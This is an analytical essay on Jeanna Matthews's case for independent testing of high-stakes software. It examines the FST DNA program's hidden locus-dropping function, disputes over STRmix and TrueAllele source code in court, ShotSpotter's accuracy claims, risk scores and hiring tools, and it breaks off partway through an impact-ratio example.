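# Jeanna Matthews's case for independent testing of high-stakes software

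## The claim and the DNA program it grew from

Jeanna Matthews is a professor of computer science at Clarkson University. She argues that outsiders who gain from finding faults should be able to test high-stakes software, meaning software whose output helps decide something serious about a person, such as a conviction, a job or a benefit. Her reasoning is mostly about incentives. The people who build and buy such software often have little to gain from exposing its mistakes, and the people it harms can rarely look for them.

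Matthews came to the subject from systems and security research. Her Clarkson University biography lists work on virtualization, cloud computing and distributed file systems, and several talks at the hacker convention DEF CON, including one in 2018 on testing criminal justice software. She is an affiliate of Data & Society, a research institute in New York, and was founding co-chair of a subcommittee on AI and algorithmic accountability at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. She has written on AI regulation for IEEE-USA, the American policy arm of the engineering society IEEE.

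Matthews's publication list at Clarkson University shows that much of the work is not hers alone. The argument about DNA software rests on two papers, one from 2019 with nine authors and one from 2020 with ten. She is the sole author of *Patterns and Anti-Patterns, Principles and Pitfalls* (2020), on accountability in AI, and of two 2023 pieces on regulation, *How Should We Regulate AI?* and *A Roadmap for Regulating AI Programs*. The list also includes statements that ACM issued as a body, such as its 2017 statement on algorithmic transparency and its 2022 principles for responsible algorithmic systems.

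### DNA mixtures and the likelihood ratio

In the New York cases that concern Matthews, analysts looked at 15 positions, or loci, rather than a suspect's whole genome. At each locus a short pattern of DNA repeats some number of times, and that number (an allele) varies from person to person. Everyone inherits one allele per locus from each parent, so a clean sample from one person shows at most 30. As Mark Dwyer, a New York trial judge, explains in his 2019 opinion in *People v. Thompson*, two people can leave up to 60 alleles and three people up to 90, and the analyst has to work out which alleles came from the same person. Sometimes the analyst can subtract the profile of a known victim, or sort the alleles by quantity because one person left far more DNA than the other. Often neither method works. Tiny or degraded samples are even harder to interpret, because some alleles fail to show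 up (drop-out) and stray ones appear (drop-in).

Probabilistic genotyping software is meant for mixtures like these, which analysts cannot interpret by eye. Its output is not a match but a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed DNA, divided by its probability if an unknown person did instead:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

Here E is the observed data, Hp the prosecution's hypothesis and Hd the defense's. A ratio above 1 favors the hypothesis that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 favors the hypothesis that he did not. The program calculates a ratio for each locus and multiplies the ratios together.

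To get from this number to the probability that the suspect's DNA is in the mixture, one also needs the odds before the test. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. Suppose the other evidence puts the odds that a man's DNA is on a gun at 1 to 10,000, and the software then reports a ratio of 1,000. The new odds are 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 to 10, which is a probability of about 9 percent. The New York laboratory's verbal scale puts ratios above 1,000 in its top category, "very strong" support. That label is fair in the sense that the odds have risen a thousandfold, but the probability is still low because the odds started very low. The 9 percent is also only the probability that his DNA is on the gun, not that he committed the crime.

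Route Fifty's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* (2017), a story republished from the news organization ProPublica, makes a common mistake when it describes the DNA on one gun as "156 times more likely than not" to include the defendant's. A ratio of 156 means that the laboratory's data were 156 times more probable if he had contributed than if a stranger had.

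### The Forensic Statistical Tool

That ratio came from the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), the program at the center of Matthews's argument. Two scientists at New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, Theresa Caragine and Adele Mitchell, invented it, and outside consultants wrote the code. The state's forensic science commission approved it based on a validation study, which tested it on samples whose correct answers were known. The laboratory began using FST in casework in April 2011 and retired it at the start of 2017. The laboratory estimated that it had used the program in about 1,350 cases.

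For years, defense lawyers asked for the source code. The laboratory refused, saying the program was proprietary, and state judges would not order it to release the code. Richard Torres, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York, recalls that his colleague Clinton Hughes eventually tried to rebuild the program from its published description. The copy, called reQBT, gave the same answers as FST on many of the validation samples and different answers on others. Hughes's team could not tell whether the error was in their code or the laboratory's.

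In June 2016, in the federal gun case *U.S. v. Johnson*, Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to give the defense the code, under a protective order that barred the experts from discussing it. Nathaniel Adams, an engineer at a forensics consulting firm in Ohio, then became the first defense expert to review FST's source code. Earlier critics had only its outputs and the published method. Adams found that the program dropped data from its calculations in ways its users might not notice. Pacific Standard's *Negligent DNA Testing Has Affected Thousands of New York Criminal Cases* (2017), another republished ProPublica investigation, reports that prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence days before a hearing on whether to admit it, and that Johnson pleaded guilty anyway. In October 2017, Caproni lifted the protective order on a motion from ProPublica that the laboratory did not oppose, and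 ProPublica published the code.

The function Adams found is called CheckFrequencyForRemoval. At each locus, it adds up the general-population frequencies of the alleles in the evidence sample. If the sum reaches 97 percent in any one of four reference populations (Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic), the function removes the locus from the calculation. True frequencies cannot add up to more than 100 percent, but the program's sums sometimes did, partly because of drop-in and partly because the program assigned rare alleles a minimum frequency. Buckleton and Curran, who defend FST, describe the rule in almost identical terms in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (2020).

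Removing a locus can hurt or help a defendant. Because the program multiplies the ratios for each locus together, dropping a locus has the same effect as setting its ratio to 1. If that locus had a ratio of 0.1, the overall figure rises tenfold and the defendant loses evidence in his favor. If it had a ratio of 5, the overall figure falls to a fifth. Neither the analyst nor the defendant was told that a locus had been dropped.

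Once the code was public, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) measured the function's effect in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*. They ran FST on the laboratory's own 439 validation mixtures, once with the function on and once with it off. The version with it off stood in for the original program, whose code nobody outside the laboratory has seen. The function removed at least one locus in 104 of the mixtures (23.7 percent). They then compared each of 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to it, for 28,000 comparisons in all. The plotted results shifted toward error in both groups, with true contributors looking somewhat less like contributors and non-contributors somewhat more like them. Five results for non-contributors changed from a correct exclusion to a false inclusion, and four changed the other way.

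The 23.7 percent figure is well supported, but the evidence for a shift toward false inclusion is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The plots use all four ratios that FST computes for each comparison, one per reference population, but the laboratory reported only the lowest. In an appendix that sorts the 28,000 comparisons by that lowest ratio, there are 23 false inclusions with the function on and 23 with it off. Individual results flipped in both directions, so the function could still harm a defendant even though the totals match. The paper also compares its false inclusion rate of 0.08 percent with the 0.03 percent in the laboratory's original study, but the rate is 0.08 percent with the function on or off, so the function cannot explain the gap. Matthews and colleagues call the number of affected samples "modest" and report "no evidence of a deliberate attempt to disadvantage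 the defense." They object that the repair was sloppy and that nobody disclosed it.

The study's authors include Adams, Hughes and Jessica Goldthwaite, a Legal Aid lawyer who had fought FST in court. They had good reason to look hard for faults, which is what Matthews wants from a tester, but it is also a reason to check their summary against their tables.

The laboratory gives a different account. Eugene Lien, a technical leader there, said in a 2017 affidavit that soon after casework began, he and his colleagues noticed a problem in FST's math that could skew results. They took the program offline, recoded parts of it, ran what they called a performance check and returned it to casework by July 2011. They did not tell the state commission because, in Lien's view, the change "did not affect the methodology of the program." The laboratory dismissed Adams's criticisms as matters of style,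 and its general counsel, Florence Hutner, told Caproni that it would continue to stand behind the science.

Other bodies took the laboratory's side. In a 2021 court filing, *State’s Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration*, New Jersey prosecutors Suarez and Elson report that the state's DNA Subcommittee "found no merit" in the defense lawyers' allegations about the laboratory's scientific processes, that an accreditation board agreed, and that New York's inspector general declined to open an investigation. They also quote John Buckleton, a developer of the rival program STRmix, and his co-authors, who call the function "minor and largely innocuous." The prosecutors were arguing one side of a case about a different DNA program, but the letters they describe are real.

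The best check on the size of the effect from outside Matthews's group is a paper that Buckleton co-wrote, *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool* (2020), and it does not settle the matter for either side. Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues built a near copy of FST and applied it to simulated three-person mixtures. When six alleles showed at a locus, dropping the locus favored the suspect on average. With five alleles it did not, and for suspects with common alleles it often did not either. These results are hard to reconcile with the description "largely innocuous."

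The performance check is harder to defend. *Quantifying the impact of post-validation modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019), a conference abstract Matthews co-authored, reports that the check compared results before and after the change on twelve samples. Only two of them lost a locus, one each. The laboratory already had 439 suitable samples from its own validation study, and running those would have shown that the change affected nearly a quarter of them.

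### The incentive argument

The 2019 paper closes by asking who, in a system like this, has any reason to find and fix such a fault. Matthews, Northup and colleagues (2020), in *When Trusted Black Boxes Don’t Agree*, turn the question into a general argument, alongside a comparison of three DNA programs. A black box, in their title, is a system whose inner workings are hidden from those who use it or are judged by it. Put in order, the steps are these:

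1. Complex software has defects. FST needed repairs within weeks of its first use on real cases.

2. Defects get fixed when someone able to fix them gains by it. With a phone app, annoyed customers leave. A defendant who says the software is wrong about him has no such pull. On her project page, Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*, Matthews asks what would happen if every bug report met the reply "you are just complaining because you are guilty."

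3. The buyers of decision software have different interests from the people it judges. A crime laboratory may want to interpret more samples, and a police department to close more cases, which is not the same as interpreting or closing them correctly. New York's laboratory built FST for itself, so builder and user were one. But it also had customers: about 50 other jurisdictions sent it samples, at $1,100 apiece.

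4. Developers who validate their own product tend to show that it works, and secrecy keeps everyone else from checking. The laboratory designed FST's validation study, chose the twelve samples for the later check, and kept the code from defense experts for about five years.

5. So outsiders who are rewarded for finding faults need access. Matthews and her co-authors call this adversarial testing. Adams is the example, since the defense hired him to find problems and a judge gave him the code.

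The ten authors conclude from this that, without a credible plan to encourage debugging, "it is irresponsible to deploy software in critical application areas." The plan does not have to involve open source code, and they say there are ways to audit software without reading its source. They extend the argument to hiring and credit.

The claim about buyers' interests is the easiest to attack, because a crime laboratory is not a prosecutor. The Columbian's *Once hailed DNA testing techniques now under fire* (2017) notes that New York's laboratory is independent of the prosecution and the defense and does work for both. FST's inventors testified that about a third of its results favored defendants. Police also have reason to want accuracy, because a false inclusion can leave the real offender free. The laboratory found the 2011 problem itself and stopped using the program while it dealt with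 the problem, which suggests that it cared about errors.

Accredited laboratories also have to validate these programs internally before using them in casework, as Buckleton points out in JURIST's *DNA Software in the Courts and the Future* (2018). Dwyer recounts that the police laboratory in Austin, Texas, lost its accreditation partly because it judged mixtures by the total quantity of DNA, much as FST did. Yet under the same kind of oversight, the New York laboratory was allowed to put a changed program back into use after checking it on twelve samples, and its overseers then found nothing wrong.

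Courts have also ruled against FST, which ought to get a laboratory's attention. Dwyer excluded FST evidence in 2015 and again in 2017, though by his own account the overwhelming majority of New York trial judges disagreed with him. New York's highest court held in 2020 that a trial judge should have held a hearing on whether scientists accept the method, but it found the error harmless (New York Appellate Digest, 2020). A few months later, New York Appellate Digest reported that another appeals court had reversed a conviction over FST evidence and ordered a new trial. Both appellate rulings came three years after the laboratory had stopped using FST. A federal appeals court upheld the use of FST evidence in *United States v. Jones* (2020) after a five-day hearing in the lower court.

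Liability has the same weakness. A city may have to pay heavily for a wrongful conviction, but only if somebody discovers that the software was wrong. Only a small share of FST cases went to trial. Defense lawyers told Pacific Standard that most defendants facing unfavorable results pleaded guilty, and in those cases probably nobody examined the results.

The premise is more plausible if it means that buyers want accurate software but suffer little from an error until someone finds it and can prove it. It is too strong if it means that they don't care about accuracy. The weaker version still supports outside testing, but much of the argument then depends on the code being secret. If the laboratory had given the code to defense experts in 2011, the ordinary pressures of litigation and accreditation might have been enough.

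## What testing of DNA software found, and how its makers replied

The 2020 paper that makes the incentive argument also reports an experiment. Matthews and colleagues reasoned that if courts trust several programs to do the same job, their results should agree, and that any differences are a good place to look for faults.

### Three programs on the same mixtures

They compared FST with LRmix and EuroForMix, two open-source programs that European laboratories use in casework. The samples came from the New York laboratory's validation study. Laboratory staff had mixed DNA from two or three people, taken from blood, cheek swabs and handled objects such as pens, so they knew who had contributed. This provided a ground truth that real cases lack, though it was slightly imperfect because some samples also contained a stranger's DNA. The laboratory never published the data. It gave them to defense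 lawyers on paper in 2012, after litigation, and the defense team had to scan the pages and transcribe part of them.

The researchers wrote code to feed the samples to each program automatically. A typical run gave about 1,200 likelihood ratios for true contributors and about 336,000 for non-contributors. They ran each program on its default settings, then changed LRmix and EuroForMix to match FST as closely as they could. For each run, they averaged the ratios on a log scale, where a figure above 0 points to inclusion and one below 0 to exclusion.

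On average, all three programs correctly scored contributors above 0 and non-contributors below 0. But LRmix excluded non-contributors more strongly than FST did, especially with its default settings, and EuroForMix excluded them less strongly. The differences for true contributors were in the same direction but smaller.

To check whether chance could explain the gaps, the researchers used analysis of variance. Its F statistic compares the spread between the programs' averages with the spread of results inside each program. With n results per program, it is

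F = n × (variance of the averages) / (variance within a program)

The F statistic was above 8,000 on default settings and below 100 on matched settings. Both results were statistically significant, and every pair of programs differed in a follow-up test.

Statistical significance means little with samples this large, because F grows with sample size. The paper does not specify which group its F values describe. If the F value of 100 describes the non-contributors, the standard deviation of the three averages was under 2 percent of the ordinary spread within a program. If it describes the 1,200 contributor results, the standard deviation was about 29 percent of that spread, which would matter much more.

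The fall from 8,000 to under 100 is more informative, because it means that most of the disagreement came from settings rather than the programs' underlying mathematics. The remaining disagreement isn't necessarily caused by bugs. EuroForMix uses the heights of the peaks in the DNA data, while LRmix looks only at which alleles are present, so their results should differ somewhat even if both work perfectly. Matthews and colleagues accept that some of the gap may reflect different models, but they do not separate differences caused by models from those caused by errors. They also report averages, not how often each program was wrong about a person, and the averages leave out tests on which a program (most often FST) gave no answer.

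The experiment did not include STRmix or TrueAllele, the two commercial programs that American laboratories mostly use. So it shows that programs of this kind can give different results, but not how much the results from those two differ.

### Settings that change the answer

In a second test, the researchers used LRmix alone and changed one setting at a time. They first varied the assumed rate of drop-out. When this rate is low, an allele that the suspect has but the sample lacks is strong evidence that he did not contribute, but a higher rate makes drop-out a more plausible explanation and so raises the ratio. They also varied theta, which accounts for people in the same population sharing alleles through common ancestry. A higher theta makes a coincidental match more likely and so lowers the ratio.

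They tried four drop-out rates and seven values of theta. In both tests, the average for true contributors, people whose DNA really was in the mixture, crossed the line between inclusion and exclusion. An analyst's choice of setting can therefore reverse the result. But the error this demonstrates is a false exclusion. It is weaker evidence for false inclusion, the error that worries defendants.

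The paper's claim about race also rests on theta. People in a small, isolated community share more alleles, so a theta chosen for a more varied population could make an innocent member of the community look like a contributor. In the paper's example, a group of Hasidic men commit an assault, and the software might include another Hasidic man who was not there. The reasoning is sound, but Matthews and colleagues did not measure error rates by group. The laboratory had removed the race of the mixtures' donors from its data.

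The researchers sorted their results by two verbal scales, New York's and one from SWGDAM, a national working group on DNA methods. The two scales often put the same ratio in different categories.

The paper's most dramatic disagreement comes from a real case, *People v. Robinson*. After Robinson's conviction, analysts ran a fingernail sample through both commercial programs. TrueAllele, sold by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, favored excluding him by a factor in the trillions, while STRmix favored excluding him by a factor of 666, which the laboratory classed as uninformative. With a fuller profile of the victim, STRmix's figure rose to 1,980. A court would take TrueAllele's result as near-certain and STRmix's as almost no evidence. A single case chosen for the size of the disagreement cannot show how common such gaps are.

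The makers have also fought with each other over settings. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele solves 1963 Winnebago cold case using “inconclusive” DNA* recounts a dispute about fingernail evidence against a defendant named Hillary. STRmix's co-developer John Buckleton had set the program to ignore peaks below 50 units. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, said that STRmix would have excluded Hillary at 30 units, a threshold for which it did have validation. Perlin sells the rival product, so he had a motive to look for this result. The defense presented his analysis to the judge.

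### Three checks and what each can miss

The argument between Matthews and the makers is hard to follow partly because forensic scientists and software engineers mean different things by "validation." Distinguishing three checks makes it easier to follow.

A forensic **validation study** runs the program on samples whose contributors are known and counts its mistakes. It tests the whole program at once, so it can reveal faults nobody has thought of. Such studies can be large. The New Jersey trial judge Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, cites a study of STRmix that pooled 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories and tested about 20 million false contributors. A validation study can still miss a fault that appears only on unusual samples. It can also miss one that changes the size of a likelihood ratio without moving it past 1, because a mixture has no true ratio to compare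 the result with. FST would have passed a study that counted only false inclusions, whether its hidden function was on or off.

**Source code review** can catch a program doing something its documents never mention, which is how Adams found that function. It can also reveal missing safeguards. In *Caneiro*, the defense expert Paul Martin noticed that an older version of STRmix lacked a routine to catch numbers too large for the memory allotted to them. But a reader can easily miss a bug in a large program, and code without bugs can still implement a poor model of DNA. According to STRmix (2021), a statement by the program's developers, outsiders had inspected its code three times and missed coding errors.

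In **independent verification and validation**, a team separate from the developer in tools, management and funding checks whether programmers built the software to its specification and whether it does what its users need. The team typically follows the engineering standard IEEE 1012. It examines requirements, test coverage and what happens after each change, so it would probably have objected to a twelve-sample check of the altered FST. The method's weakness is that it depends heavily on records, and a program with excellent records can still give wrong answers.

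### The fight over TrueAllele's code

Matthews and Mats Heimdahl, who heads the computer science department at the University of Minnesota, filed a brief in a New Jersey murder case arguing for access to TrueAllele's source code. Police had arrested Corey Pickett after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City, and TrueAllele linked him to a revolver and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for the source code, the trial judge refused, and they appealed.

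*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the appeal ruling by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, summarizes the brief. In it, Heimdahl and Matthews argued that faults are everywhere in software and can enter when developers define the problem, design the algorithm or write the code. People from Cybergenetics or law enforcement had taken part in 35 of the 36 validation studies the State produced, and those studies did not consider the code. A right answer on one sample also does not guarantee a right answer on a slightly different one, because a small change in input can abruptly change how software behaves. Heimdahl and Matthews wanted code that an expert could run, and the bug reports, change logs and test records.

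Perlin replied that the code was a trade secret in a market with at least ten competing groups. Cybergenetics had published its method and let people test the program online. He added that reading all 170,000 lines would take one person about eight and a half years. The company did offer to let an expert inspect the code under video surveillance, with only handwritten notes allowed and an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. It later dropped some conditions but kept the penalty and the rule that notes be handwritten.

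In February 2021 the Appellate Division ordered disclosure under a protective order. It held that defendants who show a particular need can have the code and development records of novel DNA software to contest its reliability before trial. It did not find TrueAllele unreliable. The judges wrote that trade secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing information, and Pickett's lawyers had already proposed barring anyone with a stake in competing software. They also reasoned that if reading the code would take eight years, as Perlin estimated, taking handwritten notes in a supervised room would not allow an adequate inspection.

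This answer to the trade-secret argument is convincing, since companies in patent cases routinely hand over code on similar terms. But Matthews and colleagues wrote in 2020, citing the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, that courts in criminal cases regularly deny code to defense experts even when a protective order would stop them from sharing it.

The judges were also skeptical of the evidence for TrueAllele. Perlin had written six of its seven peer-reviewed validation studies and advised on the seventh. Eighteen other courts had refused to order code review, but the judges thought those courts had relied on Perlin's testimony and on one another.

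### What the brief got wrong

The brief was less reliable on the history of STRmix. Heimdahl and Matthews wrote that flaws in programs including STRmix and FST had often gone undiscovered until code review in court. Their example, taken from a newspaper article, was a STRmix coding error in Queensland, Australia, which they said had affected 60 criminal cases and required new likelihood ratios in 24.

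STRmix replied that code review had found none of its 14 known miscodes. Laboratory analysts caught the Queensland miscode while using the program. The laboratory amended 24 statements before the cases reached court, some with minor changes and some with none. The judges in *Pickett* had repeated the mistake about code review, though elsewhere in the opinion they accepted that testing had found the STRmix errors first. Heimdahl later testified in *Caneiro*, and Lemieux concluded that cross-examination had shown the claims about Queensland and breathalyzers to be inaccurate.

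People noticed three of those 14 miscodes because a result looked odd, and found the other eleven by recalculating STRmix's intermediate figures separately and comparing the answers. The developers found nine of the 14, which counts against the idea that makers have little reason to look for their own mistakes. But all 14 had reached released versions, and users found the other five. They could do so partly because STRmix writes out each step of its calculation. Access to those steps is easier to provide than source code and seems to have been more productive.

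New Jersey's attorney general also backed the State. In *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae*, Deputy Attorney General Schwartz argued that defendants themselves had used TrueAllele to win acquittals and exonerations, so its reliability should not become an issue only when prosecutors rely on it. She warned that defense lawyers were already citing *Pickett* to demand code in a case that involved no DNA. She also wrote that blind source code review had "never uncovered any errors" in this kind of software. That is true of STRmix, but such review did uncover errors in FST.

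Buckleton had made the general case for the makers in JURIST in 2018. He wrote that STRmix had been tested and peer reviewed, and that its core technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo (a way of exploring many possible explanations by random steps), had been in use since the Second World War. A Seattle court had found that scientists could confirm TrueAllele's reliability without its code. In 2016, a commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics likewise did not think code review useful for finding facts in court, but said developers should allow it if the legal system asks. However long a method has been in use, a program can still implement it badly, and peer reviewers usually read the paper describing the method without seeing the code.

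The State asked the appeal judges to reconsider *Pickett*, and they refused on March 2, 2021. Two days later the state's Supreme Court paused the order so that prosecutors could seek permission to appeal. But New Jersey courts were still applying the principle of access when they considered STRmix.

### STRmix in court

Matthews's project page lists the exclusion of STRmix evidence in *United States v. Gissantaner*, a 2019 federal ruling in Michigan, among the impacts of her group's work. The federal appeals court for the region reversed the exclusion in 2021, after the judges in *Pickett* had cited it. In a passage Lemieux quotes, the appeals court said that admitting a method depends on whether people can test it, "not whether it always gets it right." Complaints about how well they have tested it are mostly for cross-examination.

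The critics got a fuller hearing in *Caneiro*. Prosecutors had charged Paul Caneiro with murdering his brother's family in Colts Neck, New Jersey, in 2018, and two laboratories had analyzed evidence with different versions of STRmix. His lawyers called STRmix a safety-critical system, like the software in an aircraft, and said no court could rely on it without independent verification and validation. They also objected that most of the research on it came from its developers or from laboratories that had bought it. The State replied that 84 American laboratories had validated STRmix and were using it, that its miscodes were publicly listed, and that code reviews had found nothing new. In its closing brief, the Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office (2025) asked the judge to admit the results as reliable.

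Lemieux did so in March 2025. A jury convicted Caneiro in February 2026 (Yates 2026, *NJ man found guilty in killing brother's family in Colts Neck*), and in May the court sentenced him to four consecutive life terms without parole (Murdoch 2026, *Paul Caneiro gets four consecutive life sentences with no parole*).

Lemieux rejected the comparison with aircraft, arguing that a failure of STRmix harms nobody directly because an expert has to explain the result, the defense can cross-examine, and a jury decides. Relying on these safeguards is reasonable when a case goes to trial, but they offer much less to a defendant who pleads guilty after seeing the laboratory's report. Lemieux also found no rule requiring independent verification and validation for such software.

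He also disagreed with Matthews about incentives. He wrote that laboratory analysts, like employees whose company has installed new software, have no personal stake in whether the software succeeds. An analyst gains nothing from a bad program, but a laboratory that has used one in thousands of cases would face a lot of rework, and some embarrassment, if a serious fault came out.

The code review in *Caneiro* is also awkward for Matthews because the defense had the access she had argued for in *Pickett* and gained little from it. Adams had three days with the older version, could not build a working copy, and did not tell STRmix's representatives about the problem in the eight months before his report. Martin looked at both versions but said he was not "bug hunting," and he called the code "quite good." The defense conceded that it had found no bugs in either version. This is weak evidence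 that there were none, since neither expert stepped through the code as it ran. The review does suggest that useful testing requires time, money and working software as well as a motive and a court order.

Lemieux overstated the case for testing when he wrote that ground-truth samples had exposed every STRmix coding error known at the time. The developers say most of the errors were found by recalculation, and elsewhere in his opinion Lemieux describes a California analyst who found three errors that way.

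The published developmental validation of STRmix dates from 2016, before either version in the case. Lemieux accepted that the developers had tested later versions but had not published the results, because journals do not want studies that repeat old ones. Outsiders therefore have to rely on summaries. In a 2021 draft of its review of DNA mixture interpretation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) concluded that there was too little public data to independently assess how reliable these methods are. It urged laboratories to release their validation data, which would not require any company to reveal its source code.

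## From DNA software to risk scores, gunshot detection and hiring

Matthews also applies her argument about DNA software to systems whose results are often harder to check. In her 2018 talk *Algorithmic Accountability & Transparency in Criminal Justice Software*, she extended her point about buyers' interests to algorithms in general.

Her 2020 article in AI Magazine, *Patterns and Anti-Patterns, Principles and Pitfalls*, gives the fullest version of this argument. It lists ten "anti-patterns," harmful trends she sees too often in deployed systems. She extends the argument beyond DNA software mainly through four of them.

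### Four recurring failures

Software trained on past decisions tends to repeat them. If a company trains a program on the engineers it hired before, and most were men, the program can learn to favor men. Deleting the sex column does not solve this, because softball on a résumé can indicate sex, just as a zip code can indicate race. Matthews cites a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then scrapped. It marked down graduates of women's colleges and résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain."

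Amazon's hiring tool doesn't fit the incentive argument well, though. The company built the tool for itself, found the fault and dropped the project without an outside tester. An employer is worse off when its software rejects good candidates, so it has some reason to check for faults. But the public learned about the tool only from a 2018 Reuters report.

A second failure is reusing a system in a setting its developers did not plan for. Matthews mentions a system for predicting earthquakes that became a tool for predicting crime. A forecast doesn't change where the next earthquake strikes, but sending police to a neighborhood affects where they make arrests, and those arrests go into the data for the next forecast. She also cites work by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru as showing that some facial recognition software had an error rate of 34.7 percent for dark-skinned women and 0.8 percent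 for light-skinned men, but their study tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, which is a different task from identifying someone.

Some companies also resist review by using contracts to forbid customers from publishing test results, and some have used hacking and copyright laws against researchers who exposed defects. Besides FST, Matthews's main case is Idaho, where people asked why their Medicaid benefits had dropped and the state answered that its formula was a trade secret. Forced disclosure later revealed wrong input data, undisclosed problems in internal testing and basic statistical flaws in the formula. Her source is a blog post by the American Civil Liberties Union, which was behind the lawsuit. Still, Idaho may be her best case outside DNA, because the people affected could see that something had changed but needed a court to find out why.

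The last of the four is transparency without accountability. Publishing a flaw achieves little unless someone has the duty and power to fix it. Matthews suggests spending some of the money automation saves on staff who investigate reported errors, can reverse decisions and earn rewards for finding bugs. She worries about how institutions divide responsibility between people and software. An official can say "I just do what the computer tells me," or a company can blame the person nominally in charge.

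### A secret risk score

Matthews (2022) listed *State v. Loomis* alongside FST and ShotSpotter as "cautionary tales" in *AI and the Pursuit of Justice*, a set of slides on AI and the law. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to prison after seeing his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. The company kept secret how it weighed the factors, and Loomis argued that this prevented him from examining and challenging his score.

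The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Eric Loomis in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers and records used to calculate his risk score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court required future reports to carry warnings, including one that the formula is secret, but a judge can't tell from that warning whether the score is wrong.

### ShotSpotter

*The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter* (Matthews, Murray and Dean, 2022) is the most direct application of Matthews's argument about DNA software to another technology. ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that listens for gunfire. When the microphones pick up a bang, software estimates whether it was a gunshot and where it came from. Company employees can overrule the software, and police receive an alert within about a minute. The paper recommends independent verification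 and validation, which Kevin Murray and Ronald Dean, who work for TestPros, regularly do.

ShotSpotter advertised an accuracy of about 97 percent and a false positive rate of 0.41 percent, citing an audit by the consulting firm Edgeworth Analytics. According to Matthews and her co-authors, those figures were based on errors that police customers reported. If officers find nothing and move on, the false alarm isn't counted. Missed gunshots usually aren't either. Edgeworth Analytics prepared an updated version of the audit, *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), for ShotSpotter, according to its title page.

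The paper contrasts this with a figure from Chicago, where 45,620 of 50,176 alerts (91 percent) in 2020 and the first half of 2021 led to no evidence of a gun crime. The paper attributes the report behind this figure to the police, but it seems to be by the city's inspector general. S.T.O.P.'s *ShotSpotter and the Misfires of Gun Detection Technology* (2022) links to it on the inspector general's website.

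SoundThinking, as the company is now called, reasonably replies in *ShotSpotter's Important Role in Improving Public Safety* that a shooter can pick up the shell casings, and that casings roll into storm drains and under cars. So the 91 percent is closer to an upper limit on false alarms than to an estimate of them. But the company concedes that some police departments investigate and give feedback much less rigorously than others, which undermines its accuracy figure because that figure depends on their feedback. If 0.41 percent of Chicago's alerts had been false, that would be about 200 false alerts. The evidence in the paper cannot show where the true number lies between 200 and 45,620.

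A live-fire test could narrow that range. Testers would fire a gun at known places and times, set off firecrackers at others, and count the system's mistakes. In response to a 2021 subpoena, a ShotSpotter vice president said the company had done no such testing in any Chicago police district as part of its service. This is the strongest point in the paper. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, a later law review article, likewise argues that the company largely skipped validation testing and error-rate analysis.

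The rest of the paper is weaker. It identifies no bug in ShotSpotter and relies on famous failures elsewhere, from a Mars probe to breathalyzers. It repeats the Queensland example from the *Pickett* brief without the corrections that STRmix's developers had published a year earlier. It also calls for a source code review as the first step. But *Of Kitchen Strainer Algorithms, Cherrypicked Data, and Ignoring Positive News*, a defense of ShotSpotter from inside the company, says that human reviewers decide whether to send an alert. If so, a code review would cover only part of the system, while a live-fire test would check the software and the reviewers together.

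### How far the analogy holds

In the DNA work, testers could check results against known answers and compare rival programs, and defendants could ask a judge for access. Only some of this is possible with the other systems.

| System | Are the right answers known? | Is there a rival to compare? | Can the person affected get access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA software | Yes, for laboratory mixtures | Yes, several programs | Sometimes, by court order |
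| Risk scores | Partly, through rearrest records | Yes, if testers can get the same case files | Loomis could check his answers but not the formula |
| Gunshot detection | Yes, if someone runs live-fire tests | Mainly 911 calls, which miss much gunfire | Through a subpoena, if there is a court case |
| Hiring tools | No, for anyone the employer rejects | Yes, but each employer sets up its tool differently | Only by suing, and then only in part |

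Rearrest is a poor measure of reoffending. Suppose 40 percent of the people released in each of two neighborhoods commit another crime, and police catch half of them in the first and a quarter in the second. The rearrest rates are then 20 and 10 percent. A score that predicted rearrest perfectly would rate people in the first neighborhood as twice as risky, although they reoffend at the same rate. High scores are also harder to check, because people who receive them are more likely to be kept in jail, where they have little chance to reoffend.

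But outsiders can test a risk score without its code if they can get the scores and the outcomes. In 2016, ProPublica did this by comparing COMPAS scores from a Florida county with later arrest records. Loomis's defeat therefore harms testing in general less than it seems to, though it still harms a defendant who wants to know why his own score is high.

911 calls are a weak point of comparison for gunshot detection. Police in Troy, New York, dropped ShotSpotter in 2012 after deciding that calls were better at identifying real gunfire. But Edgeworth Analytics cites a Brookings Institution report that 88 percent of gunshot incidents go unreported to police, and nobody can use unreported shots to check the microphones.

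Hiring is the worst fit because an employer sees how the people it hired perform but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. This is an extreme case of another anti-pattern on Matthews's list, using the data you have instead of the data you need.

### What an impact ratio reveals

Bias audits of hiring tools get around the missing outcomes by looking only at who gets through. Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women. The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one:

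impact ratio = (18/100) / (30/100) = 0.60

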